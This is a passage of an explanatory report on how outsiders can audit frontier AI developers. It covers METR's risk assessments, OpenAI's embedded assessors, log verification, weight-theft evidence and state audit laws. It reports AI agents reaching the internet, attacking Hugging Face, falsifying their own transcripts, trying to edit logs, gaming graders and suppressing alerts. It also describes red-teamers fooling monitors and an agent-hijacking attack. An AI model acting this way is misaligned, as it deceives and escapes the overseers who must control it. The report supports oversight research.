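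Independence is harder to secure, and changing how auditors are paid would solve only part of the problem. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. But when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. An assessor who needs permission to publish isn't very independent, even if unpaid. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The standard terms would matter more here, provided they let the developer correct errors but not block findings.

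There is good reason for secrecy, because attackers could reach a model's weights through an assessor who has access to them. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents at METR itself in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. The second option depends on the summaries being accurate. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the output of the AI agents he used for analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

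The shortage of assessors may be the hardest problem to solve. METR took part in nearly every major assessment of 2026, including the one that followed the Hugging Face attack. It isn't short of money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But if it fell out with one of the big developers, few organisations could replace it. Its expertise is mainly in what AI models can and will do, and most people who know how to break into a data centre work elsewhere. A full audit would need both kinds of expertise, which is why Brundage and colleagues favour letting audit organisations work in consortia.

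### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how their own staff used them and how they monitored their agents, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR could test the models itself, but it had to take the companies' word on other points, such as that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible.

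METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

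METR published the warning on May 19, a week before OpenAI's agents exploited the internal software repository to reach the internet. But METR does not appear to have inspected that repository, and OpenAI's staff could not have learned from a general warning about agents which software to fix.

Part of METR's evidence was a catalogue of cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which it updates as it finds new ones, counts 44:

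- 18 came from METR's own tests. It picked the most interesting from a larger number, having judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating.
- 24 came from public documents. Of these, 21 were in system cards, the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, and three were in an OpenAI blog post.
- Two came from companies that shared them on condition of anonymity.

The companies privately contributed only two of the incidents, fewer than one in twenty. Many of the incidents came from Anthropic mostly because it publishes so much, and the absence of Google and Meta from the public cases does not suggest that they are safer. METR cautions that companies may have missed or failed to report much worse incidents. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to score how serious each incident was within broad tiers, and seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself.

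No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs in any of the 44 cases, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That judgment is less reassuring after the October disclosure cited in California's lawsuit, which described agents that could suppress alerts. METR warned in the same month that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

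Only a small part of the Frontier Risk Report concerns security. About nine of its roughly 31 pages of findings on capabilities, alignment and monitoring cover monitoring and safeguards, but those nine pages are about harm by a company's own agents. METR's summary does not mention any examination of how the four companies protect their weights from theft.

In the assessment closest to a security test, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. It therefore concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard. That conclusion holds only as long as models have to write out their reasoning to do difficult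 work.

In October METR published the results of a similar test at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced its first four agreements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

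| Assessor | Remit | Access | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints (saved versions from training), training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some staff | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
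| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examining the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

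None of these remits covers the protection of weights or the security of OpenAI's networks. The omission seems deliberate, since OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and with safeguards for models during training and internal use. An assessor might still come across a security failure. For example, if METR read a transcript in which an agent had reached the internet, it would know that a barrier had failed, but it would have no remit to inspect that barrier.

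ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is much more than a customer would see in a SOC 2 report. The agreements seem to give more access to non-public material than AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but they fall short of AAL-2, which covers the whole company.

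The rules about talking to staff are more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

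This matters because of what went wrong in June, when OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board and let the test continue. An assessor with checkpoints and transcripts could have learned a lot about those agents without finding out what the staff decided or why.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. But it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers who know what OpenAI declined to confirm at least know where to ask more questions.

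Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an outside check, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Declining the offer is some evidence that Goodfire is independent, but it doesn't show how Goodfire would handle an embarrassing finding.

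Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved. Embedded assessment does lack established standards, but that does not explain why OpenAI kept assessors off Slack, which ordinary employees use.

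### What outsiders have reviewed at Anthropic

Anthropic made the pledge first but does not appear to have published terms as detailed as OpenAI's. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. Judging by their titles, the reviews were about sabotage by models, misalignment, and the risks of automating AI research, not the theft of weights.

There seems to be no published outside review of Anthropic's claim that its ASL-3 protections are suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. Companies often arrange private tests by outside testers, and Anthropic may have done so here. But customers have little evidence for the claim beyond Anthropic's own description of its controls.

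### Sorting OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards

On November 18, two days after announcing the assessors, OpenAI described the safeguards it had added since July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a combination of sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls, meant to prevent a disaster if any one of them fails. The Chinese news site IT Home summarises further details, including a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

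| What OpenAI claims | Whether an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| It has held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Checked in part. The public can see that OpenAI has not released it, but not why |
| Its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour | Checked in part. METR and Redwood attacked the internal system in October and found weaknesses |
| It monitors all internal deployments that use tools | The agreements may allow a check. Apollo will see monitoring systems, but would need a complete list of deployments |
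| It requires stronger evidence of alignment during training | The agreements allow a partial check, mainly by Apollo and METR |
| It uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough | The agreements allow a partial check. Transluce will see related documents, and hopes to study release decisions in 2027 |
| It trains frontier models without live internet access | Not yet |
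| Virtual machines and network barriers isolate its research systems | Not yet |
| Its strongest models continuously attack those barriers | Not yet |
| It can stop research models within 35 seconds | Not yet |

Most of the claims that outsiders can't yet check are about security, but some would be easy to test. To test the 35-second claim, an assessor could pick 20 research jobs at random, order OpenAI without warning to stop each one, and time how long each takes to stop. To test the internet barrier, the assessor could run a program inside the sandbox that tries every route it can find to a server the assessor controls. If nothing reached the server, other routes might still exist, but the barrier would have passed a fair test.

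A faster switch would have made little difference in July because OpenAI's staff took hours to begin stopping the tests. An assessor would learn more by sending the staff on duty a realistic alert and recording how long they took to use the switch.

### What an attack test proves

The most direct way to test whether a control would stop an attacker is to attack it. In a penetration test, the testers usually work through an agreed list of systems for a week or two and report the weaknesses they find. In a red-team exercise, they are given a goal, such as copying a file of weights, and choose how to reach it. The defenders often don't know in advance, so the exercise also tests whether anyone notices and reacts. An ordinary penetration test of OpenAI's repository in June might have found the flaws that the agents used, but it would probably not have revealed that the on-call staff would underestimate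 an alert.

Weaknesses can also look harmless until somebody combines them. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless because other protections stood in the way. The testers then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could give an attacker remote control of the computers the agent was using. At that rate, an attacker with five independent attempts would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

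A successful test attack proves that a gap exists, but a failed one proves much less, because real attackers may have far more time. The kind of ten-person criminal team that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop would have about 170 person-weeks in four months, compared with six for the METR and Redwood test at OpenAI. The real difference is smaller, because testers inside a company start with knowledge that criminals would need weeks to acquire. Even so, if the testers at OpenAI had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that a criminal team would also fail, especially since they were attacking a monitoring system rather than trying to steal model weights.

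AI agents make long attack tests much cheaper. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then used a great deal of computing power to have agents attack its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported in October that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services. OpenAI patched the software and decided to train its most capable models without internet access.

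That test is probably the most informative attack on containment at any AI developer so far, even though OpenAI ran it and chose what to publish. The result is credible largely because it reflects badly on OpenAI. If OpenAI later reports that its agents can no longer find a way out, outsiders will have more reason to repeat the test, preferably with another developer's model, which might try routes that OpenAI's models overlook. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers about as capable as the models tested, and OpenAI is building the sandbox to contain their successors.

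## What logs and model weights let an outsider verify

Attack tests produce their own evidence, but most other checks on an AI developer depend on records the developer already holds. Logs and transcripts can show an outsider what happened on a system if the outsider knows how the developer collected them. Access to a model can help explain why it behaved as it did, but provides almost no evidence about who else has a copy.

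### Five questions to ask about a log

Before relying on any set of records, an outsider should ask:

1. Did any system record the event?
2. Did anyone keep the record?
3. Is the set complete?
4. Could anyone have altered it?
5. Who selected what the outsider saw?

The records that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research after the July attack are a good test case for what outsiders can verify, because Wijk and colleagues published detailed checks on them. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, but the investigators had no direct access to its infrastructure.

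Agents often split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. When reassembled, the 1.2 million entries came to roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.

### What the systems recorded and kept

Each transcript recorded an agent's actions and written reasoning, with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. Without them, it is hard to tell whether one agent learned a technique from another, or to match an agent's action to an entry in Hugging Face's logs.

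The investigators worked around this by finding places where an agent had seen the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date, and estimating the times in between. To test the method, they predicted about 139,000 known times from the times around them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and estimates are less reliable in the gaps between clusters. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The resulting timeline is accurate enough to follow the attack through a day, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

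When an agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) reset, the reset erased the most recent part of the agent's transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3 to 4 per cent of what these agents did after they found the message board. Other transcripts appear to stop early. One agent's script was still posting to the board about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

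Agents also communicated outside the message board. They passed files through an external storage service and Hugging Face datasets, and left notes in other parts of OpenAI's software repository. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' communication within the repository. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but they did not check it carefully.

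These gaps are small compared with those in many break-ins. In the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, most victims had no record of who opened their mail.

### How complete the transcripts were

To find out how much was missing, METR and Redwood used one set of records to check the other:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted between July 7 and July 13, leaving out pieces of files.
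2. An AI model searched all the transcripts for the agent that wrote each message.
3. It then looked for the exact action that posted the message.

The model traced 93 messages to an exact action and six more only to an agent. It could not trace the last one to anyone. In most of the six cases, the transcript had ended before the message appeared, or a reset had erased the relevant part.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about the other 63,000 messages. The upper bound *p* on the share of messages without a known author comes from the same calculation as for audit samples, adjusted because this sample contained one such message:

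(1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99 = 0.05, so *p* is about 4.7 per cent

The same method gives a bound for the exact actions:

| What the transcripts contain | Found in the sample | Share of all messages, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the message | 99 of 100 | At least 95% |
| The exact action that posted it | 93 of 100 | At least 87% |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of activity on the board. The sample alone does not quite support the first conclusion. The second is a reasonable central estimate and is consistent with the separate estimate of what the resets erased. If 7% of messages have no matching action, about 4,400 messages lack the context that would explain why an agent wrote them.

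The check is much less useful for rare events, because each message had only about a one in 630 chance of being in the sample. If an agent had posted a single message about copying model weights, the check would almost certainly have missed it.

The sample also came from the message board, and OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used that board. An agent that attacked something without using the board could therefore be missing from both sets, and sampling more messages would not reveal it.

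### Whether anyone altered the records

The agents themselves altered some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. These alterations were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. A skilful alteration would also be hard to spot.

The investigators had reason to doubt that they had missed any large-scale falsification. They would have expected agents to make intermediate attempts between crude tests and falsifying whole stretches of a transcript, and they saw none. Agents also shared their methods on the message board, and the investigators noticed no message announcing such a success, although they did not search thoroughly for one. An agent's messages would have remained on the board even if it had altered its own transcript.

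The board is also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the repository that held it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages earlier in the month and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from the July 19 attack. They thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the board in a way that mattered, since the agents had little reason to. A copy made on July 13 and stored where the agents couldn't reach it would have been better evidence.

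In October, METR argued that developers should treat their observability tools, the software that records what their systems and agents do, as security-critical infrastructure. This seems right, because a developer that guards its weights closely but lets an agent access the logs may be unable to show afterwards what the agent did.

### Who chose the records

METR and Redwood began their first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, and got more when they asked. On the second visit, they tested the set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To do this, they took a random sample of messages from the board. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood could find the writers of only three of those in their transcripts.

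OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the agent activity, even though it had selected these transcripts specifically to show the attack. The omissions need not imply bad faith, because OpenAI searched for what it already knew about and was bound to find less of what it didn't yet know.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the main board. The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified entries. If they had stopped after the two days in their agreement, their report would have lacked one of its most important findings.

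A simple rule is also easier to check. OpenAI ran the search, and the investigators had to take its word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. But the sample of 100 messages gave them some way to check for missing transcripts. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of the agents behind a tenth of the messages, the investigators would have had only about a one in 3,000 chance of tracing at least 99 of the 100 to an author. This check depended on comparing the transcripts with a second set of records, which OpenAI also supplied.

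Outsiders have no such comparison for most incidents that developers find themselves. When Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests in July, it chose the transcripts, designed the search and judged the results. Its admission that three organisations had suffered break-ins is believable, but the public can't tell from it how many other break-ins the search missed.

### Using AI models to read the evidence

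METR and Redwood left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, because there was too much text for people to read. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, which may be too low, they came to about two billion words in total, and one person reading full time would need more than 60 years to read them. The investigators also used a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by subject.

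One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A human who checks the data can correct plain mistakes like these, although the investigators took some time to notice them.

Errors of judgement are harder to catch. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, labelled to look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second GPT-5.6 Sol reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Using the same model to check its own readings adds little if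 the bias is present in both.

The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could absorb. The investigators ran 12 searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read and use much of the results from three of them, including one for attempts to evade security monitoring.

If a model reading the transcripts reports that an agent deceived somebody, a person can open the transcript and confirm it, but confirming that no agent did something would require rereading everything. For example, the search for agents that tried to warn a human found between three and six that considered it and none that did it. The few cases are easy to check, but the finding of none depends on how much the model missed.

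Having a different model read the same transcripts would help, since it would be less likely to share the first model's blind spots or to protect that model. OpenAI may not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but an open-weight model could run on OpenAI's own computers. Hugging Face analysed the attack in much this way, according to The Record.

### What "we found no evidence" is worth

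Companies that search their logs often report finding no evidence of theft. The five questions help quantify how reassuring such a report is.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, before any search, that a developer's model weights have been stolen, and that searching the logs never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such developers, 100 have lost their weights. If the logs would reveal a theft half the time, 50 of those 100 find out. The other 950 developers find nothing, but 50 of them (5.3 per cent) have had their weights stolen. If the logs would reveal a theft nine times in ten, 910 developers find nothing, and only 10 of them (1.1 per cent) have lost their weights.

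In general, with a prior chance *p* and a chance *d* that the search reveals a theft, the chance of a theft after a clean search is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With *p* at 10 per cent it works out like this:

| Chance that the search would reveal a theft | Chance of a theft after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 59% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A search reveals a theft only if a system recorded it, someone kept the record, the set of logs searched includes that record, nobody erased it, and the person searching sees it. Even if each of these five conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all five is 0.9 to the power 5, or 59 per cent, so the search would miss about two thefts in five.

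If two independent searches each catch half of all thefts and both find nothing, the chance that a theft occurred falls to 2.7 per cent. But if the first search would miss any theft that the logs didn't record, a second search of the same logs would miss it too, and the chance stays at 5.3 per cent. To learn more, the outsider needs records from another source, such as the cloud provider.

These results also depend on the assumed starting figure of 10 per cent, and nobody knows the true figure. A reader can use a different figure in the formula, but only if the developer gives some idea of *d* by stating which logs it searched, for which dates, and what trace a theft would have left in them.

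METR (2026) disclosed that attackers were probing its public systems in May 2026 when a bug in its transcript viewer made some unpublished data accessible, including output from non-public models. METR believes the attackers did not get this data. They had tried that part of the system only in passing, and to succeed they would have had to find the bug, identify the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering a single error message. Readers can assess this argument because METR says which trace it looked for. Some doubt remains because METR has since extended its logging of database queries, which suggests that its earlier records had gaps.

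Other statements are harder for an outsider to assess. Hugging Face found that nobody had extracted its databases in bulk from the servers it examined. Dubach, in a personal blog, points out that this doesn't mean nothing left the company. OpenAI reports that agents planted a substitute software image in its repository, and that it found no evidence of any other job running the image. The strength of that finding depends on whether running the image would have left a record, and whether agents with administrator access could have changed that record. OpenAI also states outright that the incident had no effect on customer data. It may have evidence for this, but an outsider can't verify the claim from the statement alone.

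### What running a model can explain

"Access" to model weights can mean being able to run a model or examine its internal workings, which an outsider may want to do to learn why it behaves as it does. It can also mean having a copy of the model, and an outsider may want to know who has one. Evidence about one kind of access is of little use for the other.

Transcripts can suggest an agent's motive, but they can't show what it would have done under different instructions. An investigator who can run the model can test this by repeating an incident and changing one thing at a time. This could help settle whether the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find solutions, as OpenAI thought, or to understand the grader, as METR and Redwood thought. An investigator could give 200 agents impossible tasks in a closed environment and truthfully tell half of them that the grader checks only the flag.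 METR and Redwood's explanation would become much more convincing if the agents in that half calculated the flag, submitted it and stopped, and less convincing if they looked for solutions anyway.

According to The Decoder, METR says investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff. They could then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

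At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution against another attack, but it ruled out the most useful experiments. OpenAI could later allow those experiments in an environment with no route to the internet.

### What shows who has a copy

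Even unlimited use of the model would not have let METR and Redwood determine whether anyone had stolen it. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the model gives the same answers however many copies exist.

Evidence about whether model weights were copied comes from the systems around them. Storage logs can show who read which file, and network records can show how much data left and where it went. Key-management records show which people and programs requested the key that decrypts the weights.

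An outsider learns the most from these records by comparing them. Suppose the storage log for one month shows 40 complete reads of a model's weights, but the company's deployment records account for only 39. The extra read might be a backup or a theft, so the outsider would check who requested the decryption key at that time and whether a similar amount of data left the network soon afterwards. A thief who had erased the entry in the storage log would still have to alter the records of key requests and network traffic. This is much harder if the cloud provider keeps one of those records and the developer's staff can't edit it.

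Even a developer can have trouble listing every copy of its own model. According to OpenAI's report, by July 23 its staff had reported all work with the affected family of research models as shut down, and had locked down the weights. On July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. Staff with full access to the company's systems had overlooked it for six days during an emergency, so an auditor who approved their list on July 24 would have approved an incomplete one.

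OpenAI also moved the models into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. New keys help protect the copies OpenAI still holds, but they don't secure any copy that someone has already decrypted and taken.

An outsider checking for such a copy would probably start with July 19, when agents obtained access tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's secrets and identities in the cloud. The agents also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet that day. They aren't known to have taken any weights. The outsider would look in the records from those services, but METR and Redwood's agreement didn't cover them.

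### Why auditors shouldn't take the weights home

If a developer gives an auditor a copy of the weights, thieves have one more place to steal them from. The auditor's defences are likely to be weaker than the developer's. If four auditors each had a 1 per cent chance of having their copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4 per cent.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer when a programming error turned off the login requirement. An attacker found the computer and got the key to an AI company's models by asking an agent for it. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits worth around $600,000. METR was slow to notice because it often runs large tests that produce strange errors, and because the credits were free, so it received no bill that would have shown the extra use. It traced the theft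 only after realising that the extra use did not come from one of its own tests.

The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR protects its more sensitive credentials more tightly. But the attackers who probed its systems in May may have been looking for access to frontier models, and METR learned from a tip-off that it was a target. Nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model's weights the way METR could cancel the key.

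Most of what an auditor needs to know can be checked without giving it a copy:

| Method | What it can verify | How mature it is | A copy it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | What the records and systems show to someone who is there | In use at AI developers | One on a system that nobody shows the auditor |
| Supervised queries | How the model behaves | In use for tests before release | Any other copy |
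| Cryptographic hashes | That two files are identical | Routine for software; little public use in audits of weights | One that differs by a single bit |
| Tamper-evident logs | That nobody has changed the records since a given date | Proven elsewhere; no public audit of a frontier developer appears to rely on them | One made by a route that the logs don't cover |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a particular machine is running | On sale for single machines; early for large AI systems | One on a machine outside the scheme |

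On-site work is the easiest to expand. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for the most sensitive material and point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, penetration testers and possible buyers on carefully controlled terms. In supervised queries, the auditor sends questions to a model running on the developer's own computers. This protects the weights well, but the developer can see the questions and has to allow enough of them. METR and Redwood worked much faster after OpenAI raised their limit for GPT-5.6 Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

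A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A developer could give an auditor the hash of the model it submits for testing, and the auditor could later check that the model serving customers has the same hash. This would prevent the developer from submitting a safer model than the one it releases. Hashes are a poor way to search for stolen copies, because a thief who encrypts the file or alters one number in it will change the hash.

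In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry also changes the hashes that follow. The developer regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider. If the developer later provides a rewritten log, its hashes won't match the ones the outsider already has. Public logs of website security certificates work on a similar principle. If OpenAI had kept its message-board records this way, METR and Redwood could have checked whether anyone had edited them before July 20. But they couldn't have used the hashes to tell whether an entry was false when it was written, or to recover an event that no system recorded.

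With hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key, usually built in by its maker, to sign a statement of what software the machine has loaded. An outsider can check the signature without trusting the machine's owner, as long as the chip and its maker are trustworthy. An auditor could use attestation to confirm that a server releases weights only to an approved program. This would be harder across the thousands of chips that train a large model, and a flaw in the approved program could still leak the weights.

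These methods can support one another, but even together they can't prove that no other copy exists, because each one examines only particular files, machines or records. To rule out another copy, an auditor would have to search every storage device in the world, including any held by thieves. An auditor can reasonably draw a narrower conclusion, such as that copying the weights over the company network between March and June would have left a trace, and that there was none. That conclusion raises *d* in the earlier calculation, perhaps by a lot, but not to 100 per cent.

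Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to make the most demanding levels of audit feasible. A good place to begin would be a model whose training hasn't started. From the first day of training, the developer could keep a tamper-evident log of each saved version and everyone who reads it, and leave the hashes with an outsider. No one can create those records retroactively for a model that is already trained.

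## Legal powers to audit and investigate AI developers

Outside checks on frontier AI developers have mostly taken place at the developer's invitation. Even a developer that keeps a tamper-evident log from the first day of training decides who may read it, unless a law or contract gives someone else that right. According to The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack arguably missed the most important part, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. An investigator with legal powers could have examined that attack without OpenAI's agreement.

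Several governments now have rules on auditing frontier developers or reporting incidents. They differ most in what an outsider can demand to see:

| Law or agreement | Audit required? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Does it cover security? | Can officials demand logs or enter premises? | Must developers report incidents? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Yes, against the developer's own framework | The Act grants neither power | Yes, within 72 hours | The framework and a redacted audit report |
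| California SB 53 | No | Nobody | The developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights | The Act grants neither power | Yes, within 15 days | The framework and anonymised yearly figures |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, they regulate auditors | The developer, if it wants an audit | Depends on the audit | Not from developers | No | Auditors' details and the state's criteria |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Nobody | As in California | No clear mechanism | Yes, within 72 hours | The framework and reports on new models |
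| EU AI Act and code of practice | No yearly audit, but the code calls for some outside evaluation | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | Yes | Documents, information and access to models, but no entry to premises | Yes, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Mostly summaries |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, by voluntary promise | No legal rule | Internal controls | No | No legal duty | No legal duty |
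| US testing before release | No, the government tests models if developers agree | Not applicable | The criteria are secret | No | No | Nothing has to be |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois has the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement, as DLA Piper (2026) noted in July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, imposes it on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The audit works like this:

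1. The developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.
2. It hires an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
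3. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on site and takes no notes or copies.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

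This fixes a weakness of SOC 2, which lets a developer leave its research environment out of scope. A developer can't easily do that here, because its framework has to address models that get around oversight during internal use, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did in July.

But the developer still writes the framework it is audited against. An auditor may have to accept one review a year if the developer promised only to review access to its weights "regularly", but would have far more to test if it had promised to meet all 262 of RAND's controls for SL3. The vaguer promise is easier to keep, and although the law requires developers to explain how they use outside standards, it doesn't name one they must meet.

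The auditor also has no explicit right to interview staff or to test the developer's systems by attacking them. An auditor could argue that logs are "materials", but one who reads only logs and policies would struggle to learn why OpenAI's staff let the June test continue. The audit covers the Act's section on frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor would examine how the developer says it handles incidents but need not check that it reported every one.

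DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected officials to obtain some anyway, since it exempted unredacted reports in their possession from public records requests. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a court could still order the developer to hand it over.

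The penalties are small. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered, and the fine for each later violation is at most $3 million. A developer that skipped its first audit could be fined little more than the $786,000 that testing RAND's controls might cost. The fine alone gives developers little reason to comply, though most probably would anyway to avoid the publicity.

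### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a similar framework but not an audit. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but one that seldom uses them could presumably comply by saying so.

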